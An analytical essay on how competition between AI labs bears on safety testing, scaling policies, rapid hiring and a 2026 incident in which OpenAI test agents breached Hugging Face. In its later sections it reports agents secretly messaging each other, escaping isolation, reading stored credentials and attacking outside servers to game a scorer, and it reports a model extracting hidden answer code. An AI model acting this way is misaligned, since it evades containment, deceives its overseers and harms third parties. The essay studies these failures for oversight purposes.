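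Competition with China doesn't explain why a particular American model has to come out in a particular week. If Anthropic waits two weeks, OpenAI gains the most. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, described the two companies as racing each other to self-improving superintelligence and said that "neither company is acting responsibly". A government worried about China could let both companies wait the same two weeks without changing which of them was ahead.

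### What happens to testing when the date is fixed

When training takes longer than planned and the launch date stays the same, less time is left for the remaining steps, which include testing.

The best-known example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had fit its tests for catastrophic risks into only one week to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI had invited them to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model had passed the tests. A spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

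In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups days for evaluations that had once taken months, citing eight people familiar with the testing. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

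Labs can also release a model before publishing its safety test results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card, and explained that the release was experimental. It published a short card in April and added more detail later that month. xAI launched Grok 4 in July without a card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results. The card xAI published in August covered Grok 4's refusal of harmful requests, its tendency to deceive, and its knowledge of subjects useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. A lab may have run its tests even if it has not published a card, but customers and rivals have to take its word for them. In xAI's case, they had to do so for six weeks after the model's release.

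METR's summaries of its own tests are the most useful record for 2026. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a minimal set of 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks were too easy to establish one. METR judged it unlikely that the model could fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

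By September METR was getting more information. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks the models' research abilities. METR also ran a few tests of its own. For Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, METR (2026) ran five tasks to help judge whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. METR did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had kept to its own safety thresholds.

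METR (2026) dates its observations of the next model, Mythos 5.2, to 23 September, almost seven weeks before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes outside evaluations of alignment, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a private evaluator. The institute also examined how well people could monitor the model.

| Release | Model | Time for testing, or delay in documentation | Source |
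|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Six months of testing | A tester, speaking to the Financial Times |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | One week for tests of catastrophic risk; system card 87 days after release | Washington Post; OpenAI |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | First model card 22 days after release | Google |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | Less than a week for some testers | Financial Times |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | Model card 42 days after release | xAI |
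| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Quick test on 38 tasks, length not stated | METR |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days of access for METR | METR |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | System card on the day of release | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 business days of access for METR | METR |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR's observations made 47 days before release | METR |

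The rows in this table are not comparable enough to show a trend. GPT-4's six months of testing covered a wide range of risks, while METR, an outside group, had ten days of access to test for one kind of risk, and Anthropic's own tests may have run longer. The table also over-represents cases that journalists found worth reporting. It does support the narrower conclusion that OpenAI's testing periods were much shorter in 2024 and 2025 than for GPT-4.

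### Haste or faster tests

A shorter testing period can be harmless. Suppose a lab has 38 tasks and each takes an agent a day. Running them on 38 machines instead of one cuts the total time from more than five weeks to a day, with the same results. Automated grading saves more time, and if a developer shares 212 benchmark scores, the outside tester doesn't have to rerun those tests. OpenAI's explanation in 2025 is therefore plausible, at least for tests that already exist.

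Extra machines help much less with the rest of the work. METR could not find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities because it had run out of hard tasks, and people have to design new ones. Interpreting the results can be slow too. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's score depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts, which is a matter of judgement. Testers also found dangers in GPT-4 after two months, and nobody can automate a test for a problem they haven't thought of.

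Testers' accounts of what they left out can help show whether testing was efficient or rushed. METR said it needed more time to test Mythos 5, which is direct evidence of a constraint, although it also needed more tasks and information. But testers' public statements deserve some caution. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 before METR signed off on them. Testers also depend on the labs for access to the next model, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism.

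Testing earlier can relieve some of the pressure. Anthropic had almost seven weeks to act on any bad result from METR's observations on Mythos 5.2. The drawback is that METR examined an early snapshot, and a developer may keep training a model after testing ends.

Frequent releases make longer testing windows harder to fit in. METR published its summaries for Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on 9 June, 1 September and 9 November, twelve and then ten weeks apart. Ten business days is a fifth of a ten-week cycle, and doubling the window would take up two fifths if testing had to wait for a finished model. A lab can avoid that delay by testing each model while it trains the next, but then the results arrive too late to affect how the next model's training begins.

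### Whether rivals also copy good practice

Competition can reward care as well as speed. Amodei argues for a race to the top, in which one company's good practice might spread in three ways. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that a lab publishes. The public can oversee the whole industry better when a lab publishes a detailed analysis of its risks. Rivals may also match a responsible practice to attract the same recruits. Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that people underestimate these forces because they work quietly. Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and rejects the idea that a race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

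The evidence for the recruiting effect is mostly the account of Amodei, who has seen thousands of hires but also has an interest in the conclusion. Amodei does not name the practices that spread or the companies that copied them, so outsiders cannot check whether the candidate's explanation came before the rival's change of policy.

Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, then called for similar steps across the industry. This sequence fits Amodei's theory, but the accord also followed the Hugging Face breach and a month of public warnings from inside the labs, either of which could have prompted the same call.

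Documentation has improved as well. In 2025, xAI took six weeks after releasing Grok 4 to publish its card, while OpenAI published Astra's on the day of release. The change may be due to California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. Public criticism of xAI may have prompted other labs to publish sooner, but the law is a simpler explanation.

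Some evidence goes against the race-to-the-top theory. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A lab can copy a rival's voluntary practice while resisting a law that would stop it from dropping the practice later. If a race to the top were to last, the companies with the best practices would probably want them made compulsory, as Amodei does, and the others would probably resist less than Bores describes.

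Customers also push labs toward both stricter and looser safeguards. A business may choose Claude because it trusts Anthropic's safeguards and still complain when one of them stops its work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that Fable's safety filters will block some harmless requests. The company adjusted them to block fewer than the previous Fable's filters did at launch.

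### When the market pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models what customers might pay for. In its setup, one provider, such as a frontier lab, sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency suffers reputational damage or pays a fine. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by collecting more safety training data.

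In a simple case of the model, a firm's accident costs per unit of output are b/x, where x is the total amount of effective safety data and b measures how costly accidents are. Each unit of data costs the firm λ. If A is the profit the firm loses when its unit costs rise by one, it minimises Ab/x + λx by choosing x = √(Ab/λ). The firm pays for whatever part of that total the provider hasn't already covered.

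Competition makes A larger than it would be if the firms acted together, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. With five firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), A is 7/3 times as large as it would be if the firms maximised their joint profit, and each firm aims for about 1.5 times as much safety. Rivalry among the lab's customers therefore pushes safety up, but adding more firms can lower the amount of safety each one chooses, because each sells less and has less to lose from an accident.

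The provider's position is worse because a safer model benefits every firm, but the provider captures only part of that gain, through access fees it negotiates with each firm separately. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription, and has data that is only partly useful for the firms' own tasks (ρ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation). If the firms also do some safety work themselves, the provider collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximize the industry's profits. With five firms and usage-based fees, that falls to about 18%, because such fees make the firms use the model less. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage-based fees.

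The firms would collectively gain by paying the provider to do more on safety, but when each negotiates separately, none has a reason to pay for the others' benefit. A legal minimum for safety avoids this problem and never lowers total investment in the model, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy derives this result from assumptions, without data on what real companies spend. It supports the idea that labs have a commercial reason to prevent mistakes that embarrass their customers. It applies much less to the race between labs, because the main model has only one provider and safety work never delays a release. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers, but it has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to help someone else build a biological weapon.

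## How companies' own safety rules respond to competitors

A safety framework lets a lab decide how to trade speed against safety before a particular launch is at stake. The company promises that if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, the company will either have certain safeguards in place or stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each added a further condition, which depends on what their competitors do.

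### Threshold, safeguards, halt

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, tied the protections a model needed to what the model could do. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model at that level needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

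If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would first try quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security met the standard. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harsher steps.

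OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

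A company's commitment to halt training if safeguards are missing can speed up safety work even if the company never halts. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, describes the aim as a "forcing function", meaning that a company that cannot train its next model without a safeguard will hurry to build one. Anthropic (2026) reports that this worked. To meet its ASL-3 standard, it developed more accurate filters for dangerous biological and chemical content and activated the full set of protections in May 2025. The effect depends on staff believing that the company would stop.

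Frameworks have also spread between rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. This is better evidence for a race to the top than Amodei's account of recruiting, because anyone can compare the documents.

OpenAI still judges its own compliance. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for a model rated High. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

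OpenAI's halt rule had its first real test in August 2026, when the company said it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its coming Astra model and paused some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September (*Path to Astra*) and launched it two days later. Between the pause and the launch, the company introduced monitoring that added about 20% to computing costs and began rewriting its safety framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

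The title of Coggins and colleagues' paper is too pessimistic about what happened in practice, since OpenAI did slow down and pay for more safeguards. But the halt has no minimum length, and it ends once OpenAI has specified a standard it considers good enough.

### What each company may do if a rival is careless

When OpenAI announced its framework, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this line. The clause in the framework is narrower and requires OpenAI to confirm rigorously that the rival has built or released such a system, and to judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

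Anthropic had a similar exception in a footnote to its 2025 policy. It replaced that policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, treats competitors at much greater length. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It plans to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever others do. It also makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

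- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it does.
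- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress. The ability to help a novice build a biological weapon would not by itself trigger either of the commitments to delay.

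| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: may lower its safeguards | A rival has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The change, and information showing that OpenAI is still more protective than the rival |
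| Anthropic, May 2025: may lower its safeguards | A rival has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the company's trust | The overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own |
| Anthropic, July 2026: may proceed because its own models add little to the risk | Industry-wide risk is high, and this argument is part of the case for proceeding | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if the argument plays a major role | A comparison with rivals, its effect on the decision, the benefits of proceeding, and efforts to win regulation |
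| Anthropic, July 2026: must delay | A highly capable model, plus a clear lead or uniformly careful rivals | The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | Regular risk reports |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a looser condition. In the February 2025 version, Google described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. That condition can apply even if no rival releases anything dangerous. A year later, Anthropic moved closer to Google's position by separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

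OpenAI does not appear to have used its exception, and its August rewrite may change the wording. Anthropic's public log of revisions to its policy shows no use of the old footnote (Anthropic, 2026). In the July text, Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

OpenAI's conditions are also weaker than they look. The condition about overall risk gets easier to meet when a rival releases a more dangerous model, because OpenAI's own share of the total risk shrinks. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the exception or announcing that it had lowered its requirements. However, OpenAI promises to publish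 its reasoning for major releases, which might reveal the influence.

The most important difference between Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 policies is that, in practice, uncertainty about its rivals now favours carrying on rather than stopping. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to keep its required safeguards unless a rival's conduct gave it a reason to lower them. Under the 2026 policy, it has to delay only if it has clear evidence that its rivals are behind or strong evidence that they are careful. Labs seldom have such evidence about each other, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't.

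### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic gave three reasons for the revision. One was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

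Another reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to act, but policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The last reason was that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the standards for more capable models. Anthropic had introduced ASL-3 on its own at a reasonable cost. But it cited a report from RAND, a research institute, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have written easier standards for its higher levels, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

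The ambiguity of the thresholds does little to justify dropping a commitment to halt. Anthropic already handled it by adding the safeguards whenever it couldn't rule out the danger, and it kept releasing models while it did so. Unreachable standards are a much more serious problem. If Anthropic could not end a halt through its own efforts, stopping might mean leaving the frontier for good.

Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, described the revision as removing a commitment to halt development when models outpace safety procedures. That is accurate, although a footnote in the old policy had already given Anthropic a way out of the commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, is more sympathetic. It raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but favors an honest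 policy over promises Anthropic wouldn't keep.

The timing of the revision raises suspicion because, two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But crossing that threshold would not have forced a halt. It required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that Anthropic had controlled the risks of misaligned models.

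The next threshold, however, required protection against theft by states. Anthropic would have reached it when the leading model's effective training compute (a measure that combines computing power with better methods) grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. The acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer of 2026 came only months after the revision. This suggests that Anthropic would have had to seriously consider within the year whether the old rule required a halt. It doesn't prove that the rule would have required one, because Amodei was not using the old policy's measure.

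In April, Anthropic made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it likes. Later that year it delayed pretraining its next model, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is in the lead can't explain its decision, because it was level with OpenAI. A lab can evidently stop without a rule requiring it to, but a rule gives rivals an assurance that a freedom to pause does not.

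### Two clauses that release each other

Suppose labs A and B each have a policy like Anthropic's 2025 policy. Each lab will halt at a danger threshold until its safeguards score 10 on an agreed scale, but may lower that requirement if a rival is about to pass the threshold without equivalent safeguards. In March, both labs are a month from the threshold. Their safeguards score 6, and reaching 10 will take three months.

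A's leaders see that B is about to cross the threshold with safeguards of 6, so their exception applies and they lower A's requirement to 6. B's leaders reason the same way about A. In April both labs cross the threshold with safeguards of 6. Neither has broken its policy, and each can truthfully blame the other. If each had expected the other to halt, neither exception would have applied, and both would have continued in June with safeguards of 10.

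This is the stag hunt from the models of racing labs. With the same payoffs, the two exceptions reduce each lab's expected payoff from 50 to 5.

OpenAI's wording would prevent this particular failure. If both labs had to confirm that a rival had already built or released an unsafe system, neither could use the other's plans as a reason to go first. But if a lab C with no framework releases a system with safeguards of 3, A and B can both drop to 4 and still be more protective than C. C could be an open-weight developer some months behind them, and users can often remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

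Anthropic's 2026 commitments would not require A or B to wait, because neither lab is clearly ahead and neither has a careful rival to match. A could still get something in return for spending the three months first. If it could prove that its safeguards scored 10, B would have to delay until it caught up, provided both models were highly capable and no careless lab C was close behind.

### Is it better to stop alone?

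Anthropic argues that if one lab halted unilaterally, the least careful developers would set the pace and the lab that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The first payoff table in the race models partly supports this. If B skips its safety work, the chance of disaster is the same whether or not A skips too, so a careful A gives up the whole market without making anyone safer.

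That conclusion assumes that B will skip the work whatever A does. In the stag hunt, B wants to be careful as long as it is sure that A will be, so B will be careful if it believes an unconditional promise from A. A promise with an exception reassures B less, because B also has to worry that A will misjudge B's intentions and use the exception.

When the labs fear disaster less, a conditional promise works better than an unconditional one. In the original prisoner's dilemma, if A promises to be careful whatever B does, B can cheat and collect 70. If A promises only to match B, B expects 50 if it is careful and 35 if it skips precautions. The objection that a promise which can lapse reassures no one is therefore too sweeping, because the threat that it will lapse can deter a rival from cheating.

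Matching works only if A learns that B cut corners before B releases its model. Otherwise, B still collects the 70. xAI's six-week delay in publishing Grok 4's test results was longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and Astra's release.

Anthropic's new policy replaces an unconditional promise to stop development with a conditional one. The change is most defensible if rivals would ignore Anthropic's example and the company would not really have stopped alone. If nobody believed the old promise, it gave no reassurance, and Anthropic lost little by withdrawing it. But if rivals did believe it, Anthropic gave up reassurance that a conditional promise cannot easily replace. Nobody outside the companies knows how much OpenAI or Google relied on the old promise.

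Anthropic and OpenAI both now want outsiders involved. Anthropic's policy calls for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for joint action by the labs, along with government measures to change their incentives and help them monitor one another. An outside assessor who could see both A's and B's safeguards in March could tell each lab whether the other was really preparing to halt, while both could still wait until June.

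## What rapid growth does to safety practice inside a lab

A safety framework works only if a lab's staff know what it requires, know who is responsible for each step and have time to do the work. Fast hiring makes all three conditions harder to maintain. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. Calvin French-Owen, who joined in May 2024, recalled on calv.info that the company had a little over 1,000 employees when he arrived and more than 3,000 a year later. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had about 4,500 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year.

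French-Owen wrote that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly," including internal communication, reporting lines, hiring and the way the company ships products. His main example of speed is the coding agent Codex, which a team of about 17 people took from the first line of code to a public launch in seven weeks. They often worked until midnight, and five stayed up until 4 a.m. before the launch to deploy it. French-Owen doesn't say that the team skipped any safety checks. He credits the team's seniority and thinks the project would have failed without that particular group. A sprint like this therefore relies on experienced people who need little direction, and a company that has just tripled in size is short of them.

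French-Owen also thought OpenAI took safety more seriously than its critics assumed. Its safety staff, who did not publish most of their work, focused more on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons than on theoretical ones such as AI systems that seek power. He saw the company for one year, mostly from the product side, so his account is more reliable on its pace than on the quality of its safety research. But the emphasis he describes is relevant to what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents caused the danger without any user asking for anything harmful.

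### The arithmetic of tripling

If a company grows from 1,000 people to 3,000 in a year, at least two thirds of its staff have been there for less than a year. This fits French-Owen's position after a year, when he was in the top 30% by length of service.

When a company grows from 1,000 to 3,000 people, the number of possible pairs of colleagues rises about ninefold, from 499,500 to 4,498,500. Most of those pairs never need to speak, and the company can divide itself into teams so that fewer do. It then depends on someone to carry important news between teams.

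If the company picked two people at random to handle an overnight alert, there would be a 44% chance that both had worked there for less than a year. It would be sensible to put a veteran on every shift, but each veteran would then have two newcomers to cover for on top of their own job.

The effect fades as the new staff gain experience, unless the company keeps hiring. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. He described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). If OpenAI had 4,500 staff in March 2026, at most about one in six had been there since November 2023.

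In other industries, new workers have more accidents. Morassaei, Breslin and colleagues (2013) studied ten years of injury claims in *Examining job tenure and lost-time claim rates in Ontario, Canada*. Workers in their first month on a job had more than three times the risk of an injury that kept them off work as those who had been there for over a year. One likely reason is that newcomers haven't yet learned which hazards matter in that workplace, which could also be true in software. But the study counts injuries, so it can't show how often a new engineer will misread an alert. Many of OpenAI's recruits had also spent years at Meta or Google, so they weren't new to the industry.

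### How careful practice gets lost

Knowledge that nobody has written down is the easiest to lose. OpenAI ran almost entirely on Slack, a workplace chat service, and French-Owen received about ten emails in his whole time there. Chat works well for people who were in the conversation when a team made a decision. Someone who joins six months later can search for the decision, but only if they suspect there was one. For example, an engineer who doesn't know why a colleague blocked a network connection may reopen it to get a test working.

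Responsibility can also become unclear. OpenAI had no central committee for software design, and whichever team planned to do a piece of work usually decided how to do it. This helps good ideas move quickly, but it works less well for things that many teams use and no team considers its own. French-Owen called the company's main backend program "a bit of a dumping ground" and said the automated checks on its code broke more often than one would expect.

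Teams that decide for themselves also build the same thing several times. French-Owen saw about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as running an agent loop, the code that lets a model take an action, see the result and choose the next one. Suppose a lab wants a safety monitor on all six of its agent loops. If each loop has a 95% chance of being connected correctly, the chance that all six are is about 74%. One advantage of duplication is that a flaw in one loop need not affect the others. French-Owen regards all of these problems as ordinary for a fast-growing company, and says OpenAI's teams were putting a lot of effort into fixing them.

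Finally, the amount of work to check grows faster than the number of people who can check it. AI models have made this problem much worse. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus states that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If reading one engineer's daily output took 20 minutes in 2024, reading it with the same care would now take 15 hours.

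The volume of code overstates the problem, because some of it is tests, and AI reviewers can catch mistakes that a tired person would miss. But a lab that relies on AI reviewers may still miss errors, because the reviewing model can have the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the code. AI labour also doesn't appear in headcount, so even a lab that hires slowly can produce more work than its reviewers can check.

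Growth also gives a lab more people to move into safety work. Anthropic said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security starting in April 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Few companies could spare that many. Those engineers already knew Anthropic's systems, but some presumably had to learn security on the job.

### How a deviation becomes normal

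Experience does not always protect an organisation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber seals in the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets were meant to stop hot gas from leaking out. From 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded some seals during flight. They investigated, concluded that the damage was within a safety margin, and kept flying. Each safe return made the next case of erosion look more ordinary. The night before Challenger's final launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company's managers reversed it.

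Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. In her account, managers mostly followed procedure and did not knowingly break the rules to meet a schedule, but years of small decisions had changed which risks they considered acceptable. She also describes "structural secrecy", in which the way an organisation divides its work keeps information from people who would understand its importance.

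This explanation doesn't depend on rapid growth, since the engineers had worked on the seals for years. A lab could therefore slow its hiring and still drift into danger. Growth could make the drift harder to reverse, though, because newcomers who never knew the original standard learn the relaxed practice as normal.

### What OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case for testing these ideas. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of data. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI left off the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on isolated environments to contain the models. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

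Agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 that joined an attack on Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Many had impossible tasks, and they attacked mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Inside OpenAI's systems, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

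OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The dates below come from its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The news did not reach the leaders who handled the problems in July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board during a test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
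| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared internal service, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew of, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led investigators to the agents | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it to the break-in |

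The first message dates from 12 May, almost ten weeks before OpenAI understood what was going on. A team had seen part of it about eight weeks before then. The agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and OpenAI discovered nine days later that its own models were responsible.

Responders had identified the message board by 27 June. But OpenAI acknowledges that when the shared service failed a week later, the leaders in charge of the response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They repaired the service without realising that agents were cooperating through it, and the agents built a new board on 8 July.

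OpenAI also had automated monitors that could have helped. They read the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but OpenAI did not run them on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods while studying the incident. It still suggests that the main problem was where OpenAI used its monitors, and that it could have fixed this with existing technology.

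### Growth, haste or something else

OpenAI attributes the incident to misaligned model behaviour, previously unknown software flaws, missing safeguards and a weak response to early signs. Its summary does not mention growth or haste. Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine whether either contributed, because OpenAI's own investigation and planned changes were outside their scope. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked them to look only at the agents' activity around the attack.

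OpenAI's planned changes suggest that responsibility had been unclear and monitoring inconsistent. The company will specify which teams must respond to a misalignment incident, who can stop an activity and who can approve restarting it. It is also setting a minimum level of monitoring for all its research environments. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

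Unclear ownership and poor communication therefore explain a good part of the delay, but that doesn't prove that fast growth caused them. OpenAI gives another plausible reason, that the behaviour was new and did not fit the usual categories of a safety or a security incident. A security engineer might see a compromised server, while an alignment researcher would see agents conspiring. Even a company with no new staff could have had trouble connecting the two views.

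Comparison with other labs also weakens the argument that headcount growth was to blame. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that models broke out of tests and into outside systems. Google and Meta are long-established companies that did not triple their staff in the preceding year. This kind of failure can evidently happen without fast hiring, though fast hiring could still explain why OpenAI took so long to recognise its own. It would help to know how long the staff on call on 27 June had worked at OpenAI, and whether they had heard about the activity in May.

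More direct evidence of haste comes from a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The newspaper reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. The newspaper had seen the messages, and the warning closely matches the monitoring gap that OpenAI later admitted.

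However, a release deadline doesn't fully explain what happened in July, since the main model was never meant for release. The emails show that executives put speed ahead of a warning about monitoring, but not that the same executives chose to leave the monitors off ExploitGym.

Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, said that OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a research lab that had grown at astonishing speed for four years and cared more about beating its rivals than about protecting its own systems. His remark appears in 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report. Saxe blames both growth and competition, but gives no way to tell how much each contributed.

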